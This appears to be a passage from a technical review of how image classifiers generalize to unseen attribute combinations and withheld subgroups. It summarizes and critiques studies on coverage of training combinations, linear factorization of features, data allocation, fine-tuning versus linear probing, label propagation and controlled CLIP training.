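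Mahajan and colleagues designed CRM for groups absent from training, but some later comparisons leave out that setting. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists CRM with worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA and 74.7% on MetaShift, which are its scores when all groups are present in training. A method called CPT scores higher on all three, at 93.5%, 92.0% and 83.2%, but those figures don't measure how either method performs when a group is absent.

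## How many combinations training must cover, and what features result

CRM can extrapolate from a few combinations if the data have an additive form, but ordinary training does not rely on that form. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues measured how many of the combinations an ordinary network has to see before it can generalize to the rest. In a 2026 follow-up, they asked what a network's features must look like if it does generalize.

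Large datasets don't necessarily cover every combination. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, many pairs of common adjectives and nouns rarely or never appear, such as "tiny" with "seat" or "melted" with "apple". Adding more images of the same kind would mostly add examples of combinations that are already common.

### Training on part of the grid

The 2025 study used the n-by-n grids described earlier, in which training pairs each value of one attribute with k values of the other. For example, with n = 3 and k = 2, the digit 1 might appear in red and green, 2 in green and blue, and 3 in blue and red. The test consists of blue 1s, red 2s and green 3s.

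Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on five datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, rendered animals on various backgrounds (PUG), and a new set of abstract shapes called FSprites. The number of values per attribute ranged from 6 in dSprites to 60 in PUG.

To give the networks the best possible chance, they kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy on the test combinations, which a developer without such data couldn't do. The results are therefore optimistic, which makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so.

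They also had one network predict both attributes, expecting this to encourage it to reuse features. This may have hurt instead, since Madan et al. and Camposampiero et al. both found that separate networks did much better on unseen combinations.

### More combinations or more images

At n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on new images of the six training combinations. On the three unseen combinations, accuracy on the harder attribute of each dataset fell by 27 to 95 points, including about 78 points for the digit in the coloured digits. Accuracy on the easier attribute fell much less, from 3 points for orientation in FSprites to 17 points for object colour in Shapes3D.

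A drop of 95 points leaves an accuracy of about 5%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three values. A likely reason is that the network learns misleading correlations from the missing combinations. If training never includes a blue 1, the network treats blue as evidence against the digit 1, just as it treats a land background as evidence against a waterbird when training includes no waterbirds on land.

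Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more images of the same combinations would help. They increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images for Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and to as many as 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones.

However, this test used k = 1, so each digit appeared in only one colour. The two labels always changed together, so a network couldn't learn from any number of images which output should follow the digit and which the colour. A network that always predicts one of the training pairs gets at most one label right on an unseen combination, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the test's design. A repeat on MPI3D with n = 3 and k = 2 is better evidence, and more images didn't help there either.

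Training on more combinations helped, even with the same number of images. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations, averaged over the two attributes, for ResNet-50 and a transformer.

| Dataset | Partners per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
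| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

Doubling the number of partners on the coloured digits raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points. On FSprites, doubling the number of images rather than partners made the transformer perform worse. The researchers write that the transformer never generalized better than ResNet-50, but it did generalize better on the coloured digits with four partners.

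Accuracy also rose when they increased n and left k unchanged. This is surprising, because training then covers a smaller share of the grid. With two partners per value, coverage is 67% at n = 3 but only 20% at n = 10. The larger grid also has more possible wrong answers. So the number of different values matters as well as the coverage. Su and colleagues similarly found that training on more subclasses helped on unseen ones. Accuracy may rise with n because memorizing each combination separately becomes harder as the number of combinations grows.

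### Three phases of feature learning

To find out why coverage matters, Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' features on images of all combinations, including the unseen ones. They measured three properties:

- *Decodability* is the accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the features with all combinations available.
- *Linearity* is the share of the variation in the features (R²) that a sum of one vector per attribute value accounts for.
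- *Orthogonality* is the average cosine between the vectors of one attribute and those of the other. A cosine of zero means a right angle.

They describe three phases, which are levels of coverage and not stages of a single training run.

| Share of combinations in training | Decodability | Linear structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
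| 25% to 75% | 100% | Starts to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

These limits are approximate. In the paper's summary, the second phase starts at 10% and the cosine limit is 0.2. The first phase is also partly a result of the experimental design, because a dataset with ten values per attribute has 10% coverage at k = 1, where the two labels always change together.

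In the second phase, the features contain all the information needed, but a classifier fitted only to the seen combinations makes errors on the others. Retraining the last layer on BREEDS revealed a similar problem. The accuracies of 60% to 80% are averages over two attributes, so a network could reach them by classifying one attribute correctly every time and the other only 20% to 60% of the time.

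Linearity and accuracy rose together as coverage increased. This doesn't show that linear features cause better generalization, since coverage could improve both separately.

### Linear factorization

Features have a linear factorization if the feature vector of each combination is the sum of one vector for each of its attribute values. For example, a network might represent each image with two numbers, with the vectors blue = (1, 0), red = (3, 0), circle = (0, 1) and square = (0, 4).

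| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Red | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |

If red squares are missing from training, the other three combinations still determine their features:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

(3, 4) = (3, 1) + (1, 4) − (1, 1)

CRM uses the same signed sum, but applies it to the logarithms of probabilities instead of a network's features.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if features have this form, two partners per value are enough to build a linear classifier that is right on every unseen combination. The construction has three steps:

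1. Average the features of the training images for each combination. With two partners per value, this gives 2n averages.
2. Each average is the sum of two unknown vectors, one per attribute. Solve these equations for the vectors.
3. Add the vectors to obtain the features of every unseen combination, and fit a linear classifier to the whole grid.

The solution isn't unique, since adding a vector to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum unchanged. The 2025 proof doesn't account for this and gives the number of independent equations as 2n, but the error is harmless because step 3 uses only the sums. The 2026 paper gives the correct maximum, 2n − 1, which is also the smallest number of combinations that CRM needs.

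The proof also assumes that the vectors of the two attributes together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so they are as independent as possible. This assumption often fails for attributes with a natural order. In the 2026 study, one dimension captured almost all the variation among the six sizes in dSprites, but independent vectors would need five. A linear classifier can still separate points along a line, so the assumption is sufficient but not always necessary.

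### Why theory needs fewer combinations than networks do

With ten values per attribute, the theorem requires 20 of the 100 combinations in training, but most networks needed more than 75 to exceed 90% accuracy. At n = 3 and k = 2, training met the theorem's requirement exactly, but accuracy still collapsed.

There is no contradiction, because the theorem assumes additive features and concerns only how much data the classifier on top of them needs. A network trained from scratch must also learn the features, and its training loss is no lower with additive features than with others that fit the seen combinations equally well.

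High coverage seems to make additive features the easiest way to fit the data, but neither study establishes how much coverage is enough. The 75% threshold comes mostly from experiments with one type of network on simple, computer-generated images. On one such dataset, FSprites, ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% even when training covered 93% of the grid.

### The features that generalization requires

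In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that a developer trains a linear classifier on them, using any of several permitted sets of combinations. They set three requirements:

- *Divisibility:* every combination has its own region of the feature space, where the classifier predicts that combination.
- *Transferability:* whichever permitted set the developer uses for training, the classifier is right on the whole grid.
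- *Stability:* two classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

Divisibility alone limits how many attributes a network can handle, because it requires at least as many feature dimensions as attributes, however many values each attribute has. For example, three two-valued attributes have eight combinations. If the features have only two dimensions, a linear classifier separates the values of each attribute with a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region.

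The main theorem concerns attributes with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets containing half the grid's combinations plus one, or all sets containing an anchor combination and, for each attribute, the combination that differs from the anchor only in that attribute. If all three requirements hold, the features must have a linear factorization. Changing different attributes must also shift the features in orthogonal directions, as in the table above, where changing blue to red adds (2, 0) and changing a circle to a square adds (0, 3).

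The proof is easiest to follow for the anchor sets:

1. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier with the widest margin, meaning the widest empty strip between the two classes.
2. In an anchor set, only one training example has the changed value of a given attribute, so that example must lie on the edge of the strip.
3. Every combination is the changed example in some anchor set, and stability means that all the sets produce the same strip. Every combination therefore lies on one edge or the other, whatever its other attributes are.
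4. The shortest line across the strip must then connect two combinations that differ only in this attribute. Changing the attribute always shifts the features by the same vector, straight across the strip. Changing any other attribute moves them along an edge, at a right angle to that shift.

The converse also holds for two-valued attributes, so additive features with orthogonal shifts guarantee that such classifiers generalize. Additivity alone is not enough. Suppose changing a circle to a square adds (−2, 2) instead of (0, 3). The blue circle is still at (1, 1) and the red circle at (3, 1), but the blue square is now at (−1, 3) and the red square at (1, 3).

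If a developer trains a colour classifier without red squares, the boundary with the widest margin is where the first coordinate is 2, which puts the red square on the blue side. A rule that predicts "red" when the coordinates add up to more than 3 would classify all four combinations correctly, but its margin is narrower. The guarantee in the 2025 paper therefore applies to a classifier built from the recovered vectors, and ordinary training might not find that classifier.

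### Dependence on stability and a linear classifier

The paper's title states that compositional generalization "requires" linear, orthogonal features. This is too strong if generalization just means correct predictions. If the red square in the original table moves from (3, 4) to (4, 4), the features are no longer additive, because red now shifts circles by 2 and squares by 3. But widest-margin classifiers for colour and shape trained on any three of the four combinations still classify the fourth correctly.

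Stability fails in this example. The colour boundary lies at a first coordinate of 2 when red squares are missing from training and at 2.5 when red circles are missing, which changes the probabilities but not the predictions on the four combinations. A considerable departure from additivity is therefore possible even when every permitted training set leads to correct predictions.

Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and leave approximate versions of it to future work. They also give examples in which every combination is classified perfectly but the features are far from additive, with R² as low as 0.32. Those examples require only that some correct linear classifier exists, so they drop both transferability and stability and don't show the effect of dropping stability alone.

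The theorem also assumes that the classifier is linear, since a flexible enough classifier could memorize any features that differ between combinations. If a network has non-linear layers after its features, the researchers count those layers as part of the encoder. The theorem then constrains only the input to the last layer, and the earlier features can have any form that the later layers can convert into that input.

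Keeping the features fixed is another simplification. Developers usually train the features once, on one dataset, and don't check whether a classifier would change if they retrained it on other combinations.

### Evidence from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Both studies also tested networks pretrained on large image collections. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions, while DINO learns from images without labels. Both studies kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only classifiers on top of them. The test combinations were missing from the classifiers' training data but may have appeared in the pretraining data.

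In 2025, Uselis and colleagues applied the three-step construction with two partners per value. The best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute of every dataset, but no network was perfect on everything. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on shapes, sizes and orientations.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on larger shares of the FSprites grid. Each table cell gives a linear classifier's accuracy on unseen combinations, then a small non-linear classifier's.

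| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| Large transformer, DINO | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| Large transformer, CLIP | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Even 25% of this grid pairs each value with three or four values of the other attribute, more than the theorem requires. Accuracy kept rising with coverage, so the features were at best partly additive and orthogonal. The non-linear classifiers usually did better than the linear ones, especially with DINO, so a linear classifier can't use all the information that generalizes.

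The 2026 study measured the structure directly in almost 30 pretrained models. Before calculating R², Uselis and colleagues discarded the parts of the features that their linear classifiers didn't use and scaled the remaining directions to equal variance. Without the scaling, one strong attribute can dominate the score. In a toy example, features with no information about the second of two attributes had an R² of 0.99 before scaling and 0.56 after.

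| Measure | Pretrained networks | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear factorization | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Average absolute cosine between attributes | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

Within a single attribute, the average cosine in the pretrained networks was much higher, at 0.53 to 0.55. The features thus have some of the predicted structure, but an R² of 0.4 to 0.6 is far from 1. The low cosines between attributes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of CLIP ViT-L/14's features, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

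Networks with a higher R² were generally more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation held on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG, though it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. It also held when CLIP-style text descriptions, such as "A picture of a small object", served as classifiers in place of newly trained ones.

In the main experiment, the classifiers trained on a random 10% of combinations. This test is easy because each combination in this version of dSprites has 43 neighbours that differ from it in only one of six attributes, so about 99% of unseen combinations have a neighbour in the training set. The correlation persisted even when the classifiers trained on only 0.1% of combinations, which leaves few unseen combinations with a neighbour in training.

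A correlation across models can't show that more additive features cause higher accuracy, because better networks could have both for other reasons. The R² score also increased with the amount of data used to train the classifiers, so it doesn't depend on the pretrained features alone.

### How many examples of each group to collect

Coverage measures only whether a combination occurs in training. A developer who collects data must also decide how many examples of each group to include. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for four groups, formed by combining two classes with a two-valued attribute. Every group appears in training in all of its experiments, but in one training set the smallest group has only 28 of 9,000 images.

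In a model where each attribute shifts its own block of features and the rest is Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the best linear classifier can be calculated from the groups' shares of the training data. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% over the four groups, but they are not the only good choice, since a tenth of the mixtures tried reached at least 91.8%.

Experiments with real networks gave consistent results. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 95.3% with equal shares and 95.9% to 96.6% with the best tenth of 343 mixtures. Some of that difference is probably luck, since the researchers ran each mixture only once and selected the best.

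The formula also gives the direction in which a small change in the shares would raise accuracy most. Pan and colleagues compared following this direction with moving straight towards equal shares, from three unbalanced starting points on each of four datasets. After 15 steps, following the calculated direction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases. When the smallest Waterbirds group started with 28 images, this method reached 73.2%, compared with 65.8% for moving towards equal shares.

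From the same starting point, they also tested the calculated shares without collecting new images, by repeating or discarding existing ones.

| Training set | Size of each group | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 / 28 / 6,404 / 1,444 | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Images repeated, equal shares | 6,404 each | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| Images repeated, calculated shares | 5,799 / 857 / 6,404 / 811 | 82.1% | 54.1% |
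| Images discarded, calculated shares | 190 / 28 / 209 / 27 | 90.1% | 84.8% |

Reaching equal shares by repeating images required using each of the 28 images about 229 times. This didn't improve worst-group accuracy, while discarding 95% of the dataset more than doubled it. The table omits the result for reaching equal shares by discarding images because the published worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the published average over all groups (77.7%), which is impossible.

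So a handful of examples can be very valuable if the common groups don't overwhelm them. But extending the method to an absent group would be difficult, because it requires labelled examples from all four groups. Pan and colleagues use the network's accuracy on each group to estimate how easily it can distinguish each attribute.

Their theory also assumes a separate block of features for each attribute, which makes the features additive and orthogonal. In the 2025 experiments, networks trained from scratch developed this structure only when the training data covered most of the grid. Neither those experiments nor the allocation study measured how accuracy changes as the first few examples of an absent combination are added to the training data.

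## What pretraining and unlabelled data change

Developers usually build an image classifier by adapting a backbone, a network already trained on a large collection of images. This complicates tests on absent groups because the subclasses that BREEDS withholds are ImageNet classes, and ImageNet is one of the most common datasets for pretraining. A network adapted on Living-17 training data that contains no papillons might already have learned from more than a thousand photographs of them during pretraining.

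### What the backbones had already seen

The form of this earlier exposure matters. A backbone trained to predict the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K has already learned to recognize papillons as a separate class, so a new last layer only has to group them with other dogs. Self-supervised pretraining uses the same images without labels. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably include many papillons, some of them identified as dogs in the captions.

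Two studies of BREEDS used self-supervised backbones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, started from MoCo-v2. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, started from SwAV, which sorts images into clusters and learns to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster. Both backbones had trained on all of ImageNet-1K without labels, so the withheld subclasses were absent only from the labelled data. No target labels leaked into training, as both papers point out.

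| Study | BREEDS tasks | Backbone | Earlier exposure to withheld subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | All four | None (trained from scratch) | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Living-17 | None (trained from scratch) | None |
| Su and colleagues, main experiments | Living-17, Nonliving-26 | None (trained from scratch) | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | Living-17, Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | Images without labels |
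| Kumar and colleagues, extra tests | Living-17 | CLIP | Unknown, probably captioned images |
| Cai and colleagues | Entity-30 | SwAV | Images without labels |

The scores in the first three rows measure generalization to subclasses absent from training. With MoCo-v2 or SwAV, the network has already seen unlabelled images of the test subclasses, so the score measures how well labels for other subclasses carry over to them.

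Pretraining can also show a network attribute combinations that are held out of the later training data. Mahajan and colleagues removed waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training data but started from pretrained networks. ImageNet has several classes of ducks, geese and other waterbirds, and some of those photographs must show the birds on land.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

Two common ways to adapt a backbone are full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, and linear probing, which keeps the features fixed and trains only a new last layer. Full fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on data like the training data. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on ten shifted test sets, including Living-17 and Entity-30. On the source, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%, but on the target, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

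Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal, and v starts at zero. In all the training examples, x₂ = 0.

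- *Linear probing* changes only v, which ends at 2. The output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct for every input.
- *Full fine-tuning* changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, it ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Because x₂ is always zero in training, b₂ has no effect on the loss and stays at 1. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.
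- *Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning* starts its second step with v = 2. The training loss is already zero, so nothing changes and the output stays correct.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on inputs outside the span of the training data, however early training stops. They prove that the two-step method avoids this only when the pretrained features are perfect. They also say that good features can come from pretraining on inputs that cover both source and target. The theory is therefore mainly about preserving what the network learned in pretraining, and it doesn't explain how a network could handle a group absent from every stage of training.

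The next table gives their results on BREEDS alongside the original results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The MoCo-v2 backbone is also a ResNet-50, and the CLIP backbone is a transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Backbone and method | Living-17, source → target | Entity-30, source → target |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.4 → 58.2 | 89.3 → 51.2 |
| MoCo-v2, full fine-tuning | 97.1 → 77.8 | 93.6 → 60.7 |
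| MoCo-v2, linear probing | 96.5 → 82.2 | 90.6 → 63.2 |
| MoCo-v2, two steps | 97.8 → 82.6 | 93.7 → 62.3 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 97.8 → 81.5 | – |
| CLIP, linear probing | 97.5 → 87.6 | – |
| CLIP, two steps | 98.0 → 86.1 | – |

The two-step method roughly matches linear probing on target accuracy, but also keeps the higher source accuracy of full fine-tuning. At least on Living-17, pretraining matters much more than the choice of method. Even full fine-tuning beats training from scratch there by almost 20 points.

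The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Target features moved less, as predicted, but in the simplified theory the features of target inputs outside the training span would not move at all. The two-step method moved both by about a twentieth as much, which fits the theory better. The ranking of the methods also depends on the backbone. With MoCo-v1, an older and weaker backbone, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the Living-17 target and linear probing reached 66%.

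Kumar and colleagues chose settings for these methods, such as the learning rate, using only source data. When they instead chose them by target accuracy, the accuracy of linear probing on Entity-30 rose from 63.2% to 69.2%. That gain is larger than any difference between the three methods, so results tuned on target images can't be compared with results that weren't.

### Later work on when pretraining helps

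Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, asked which kinds of failure pretraining can prevent. They made four altered versions of ImageNet. In two, the test data contained nothing new. One of these had a colour tint that matched the class in training but not in the test, and the other had class proportions that differed between training and test. The other two tested on something that training lacked, random tints in one and upside-down images in the other.

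The researchers compared pretrained networks' test scores with those expected from networks trained from scratch with the same source accuracy. The pretrained networks did substantially better on the random tints and upside-down images, but hardly better on the other two. This held for both full fine-tuning and the two-step method. The researchers conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct biases in the training data.

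They support this with a theorem on logistic regression, which fits a single layer of weights. If the training inputs lie in a subspace and the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at:

final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the initial weights orthogonal to the subspace

The starting point therefore affects only inputs that extend outside the subspace.

This suggests that the initial weights may matter for an unseen subclass but not for a missing combination, because an unseen subclass may have features in directions that no training image covers. If features are additive, the features of a waterbird on land are a signed sum of those of the other three groups. They lie in the subspace spanned by the training features, so the training data alone determine the prediction.

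By the paper's definition, a missing combination is outside the training support, so pretraining should help according to the rule of thumb. But the training data are also biased, and in experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, ERM did badly despite pretraining when the training data had no waterbirds on land. However, the theorem covers only a linear model on fixed inputs, and a different backbone would also change the features.

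### Label propagation from unlabelled target images

Unlabelled target images, unlike new weights, add information about an absent group because they show which images resemble each other. If a chain of similar images connects bloodhounds to papillons, a classifier can extend the label "dog" along it, which is called label propagation.

Cai and colleagues give conditions under which the method works. They divide the data into components, each made up of a source part and a target part that share a correct label, such as two breeds of dog. Two images are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or altering the colours, can turn them into the same image. The method trains a classifier to agree as closely as possible with the source labels while rarely changing its prediction when an image changes slightly.

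The main condition, the *expansion assumption*, applies to every set of images that makes up at most half of a component. The set and its neighbours together must either be at least c times as large as the set alone, where c is greater than 1, or cover the whole component.

Suppose a component is half bloodhounds and half papillons, and a classifier labels all the bloodhounds "dog" and all the papillons "fox". With c = 1.5, the papillons and their neighbours make up at least 75% of the component, so at least half of the bloodhounds have a papillon as a neighbour. Small changes can turn both images in such a pair into the same image, so the classifier must change its prediction somewhere between them. A classifier whose predictions rarely change this way can't split the component like this, and the source labels determine which label it gives the whole component.

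The resulting bound is:

target error ≤ max( (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 ) × 8rμ/γ

Here μ is an upper limit on the share of images for which a small change alters the prediction. The margin γ is how much more often the initial classifier predicts the correct label than any other label on each source part. The ratio r is the largest ratio of a component's target share to its source share. It resembles an importance weight, but is finite for an unseen subclass as long as the component also contains a seen one. The bound holds even if the initial classifier is wrong on every target image. With c = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.5%, the error bound is 15%.

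If no chain of neighbours connects papillons to other dogs, the assumption fails, and a classifier could label every papillon "fox" and still be consistent. Small changes are unlikely to make raw photographs of two breeds identical. Cai and colleagues therefore rely on the SwAV features to bring similar subclasses together, but do not check whether the assumption holds for those features.

They adapted FixMatch, which was designed for training with few labels. They first fine-tuned the backbone on 157,487 labelled source images from Entity-30, then continued training on those images together with 150,341 unlabelled target images. In FixMatch, the network predicts a label from a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image. If its confidence is at least 95%, it is trained to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Two other methods, DANN and MDD, used the target images to make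 source and target features more alike.

| Training on Entity-30 | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

All four networks started from the same backbone, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them. FixMatch's gain of 16 points comes from its use of the target images. About four of those points depend on an extra step that pushes the predicted class proportions towards those of the labelled data, without which FixMatch reached 68.5%. The step suits BREEDS because the labelled and target data have the same class proportions, but a developer couldn't assume that elsewhere.

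The confidence threshold may also be a weak safeguard. Su and colleagues found that networks are often confidently wrong on unseen subclasses, and FixMatch would train on those wrong labels. FixMatch evidently still helped overall on Entity-30, but Cai and colleagues tested no other BREEDS task.

### CLIP with controlled training combinations

It is hard to know what data the original CLIP was pretrained on. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training their own CLIP models from scratch. They combined a base set of mostly natural photographs with images in five other styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. The images covered 345 object classes, and the models had to choose among these classes.

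For each tested style, the researchers left 15 classes, including lion, banana and saxophone, out of the training images in that style. A model might train on photographs of lions and sketches of other animals, and then be tested on a sketch of a lion. They kept the training sets about the same size for each tested style, though the photographs-only set had slightly fewer images. The table gives accuracy on the 15 classes in the tested style.

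| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| All styles except the tested one | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| All styles, without the 15 classes in the tested one | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
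| All styles and classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped considerably with clipart and sketches but hardly at all with paintings. Surprisingly, adding sketches of the other 330 classes didn't help the models recognize sketches of the withheld 15. The "photographs only" and "all styles except the tested one" rows test a new attribute value, while the rows that add the tested style without the 15 classes test new combinations. The new combinations were about as hard as the new values or slightly harder, even though the models had seen the tested style in training.

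Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to associate sketches with the 330 classes they had seen in that style. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the withheld classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which supports their explanation. The models may still have associated sketches with the classes shown in the new sketches, but they could not choose those classes as answers. The same kind of misleading correlation arises in Waterbirds when a group is missing.

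Generalization failed most clearly on Quickdraw. A model trained on all styles recognized 50.7% of doodles from seen classes but only 1.7% from withheld ones. Half of the captions for images in these styles named the style, so the researchers also tried captions that never did. Those captions brought the final features of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on withheld classes fell to 0.7%. In the earlier layers, doodles still shared fewer important neurons with other styles. The researchers conclude that generalization requires shared processing throughout the network, but their evidence is only correlational because they didn't intervene on the earlier layers.

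They also tested how much a few examples of the absent combination help. As they added images of the withheld classes to training, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of images for most styles. For quickdraw, it rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so the first few images helped most.

The pattern was less clear with larger base datasets. With CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, models that saw part of the tested style did slightly better than those that saw none of it (51.7% against 51.2% on sketches). But CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, so the withheld combinations were probably present in the training data.

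### When only the group labels are missing

Sometimes a group is present in the training data but nobody has labelled it. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a method for this case called MARLA. It adds a small correction to the scores, or logits, of a classifier trained with ERM:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data and run the classifier on it.
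2. Give each example a weight that grows with the probability the classifier assigned to wrong labels.
3. Find the few directions in which the weighted examples' features vary most.
4. Keep the network fixed and learn a correction to the logits that depends only on those directions.

In the tests with partial knowledge, the researchers knew only some of the relevant groups when they chose settings, but evaluated the model on all of them. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they might know each patient's race but not gender, then measure accuracy on every combination of the two. They withheld only group labels, and state that every group is present in the training distribution.

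MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine such tests, on two sets of hospital records and two of the three CivilComments tests. Its lead over the next best method was only 0.8 to 2.4 points, often within the variation between runs. Its lead over ERM was much larger on some datasets. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.0% to between 65.2% and 66.8%, depending on which identity group was known. On CheXpert it rose from 41.7% to about 73%, but another method, Evidential Alignment, reached about 76%.

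These results don't show that MARLA works on absent groups. It uses examples that the classifier handles badly to find which directions to correct, and an absent group provides no examples. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation data must contain the relevant failures, and that the method can't recover features the network lacks. Their networks for photographs and X-rays were also pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

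### Generalization, recall and adaptation

A high score on a withheld group can support three claims. The first is that the model generalizes to a group it has never seen. This requires that the group be absent from the pretraining data, the later training data and the data used to choose settings. BREEDS networks trained from scratch come closest to meeting this condition, as do the CLIP models of Kempf and colleagues when the base data contain few images in the tested style.

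The second possible claim is that the model recalls something from pretraining. To measure this, researchers could pretrain one backbone on all of ImageNet and another with the withheld subclasses replaced by the same number of other images. None of the BREEDS studies above made this comparison, but two of their results suggest that exposure matters. On Living-17, linear probing on MoCo-v2 reduced the drop in accuracy from 34 points to 14. Su and colleagues tested a backbone pretrained without the withheld subclasses, and it reduced the drop on ImageNet-25 by only about 2 points. The datasets and pretraining methods also differ, so exposure may not explain the whole difference.

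Another option is to undo the exposure after pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) applied an unlearning procedure to CLIP before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Models fine-tuned with existing methods still lost much of their accuracy on the test sets least like ImageNet. This control depends on how complete the unlearning is, since any remaining knowledge would still raise the score.

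The third claim is that the model adapts using target data. Cai and colleagues tested this by comparing methods that start from the same backbone, with and without the target images. Adaptation is useful if a developer can collect unlabelled images once the model is in use. It can't help with the first photograph of a newly catalogued species, and recall can't help either if no photographs of the species existed when the backbone was trained.
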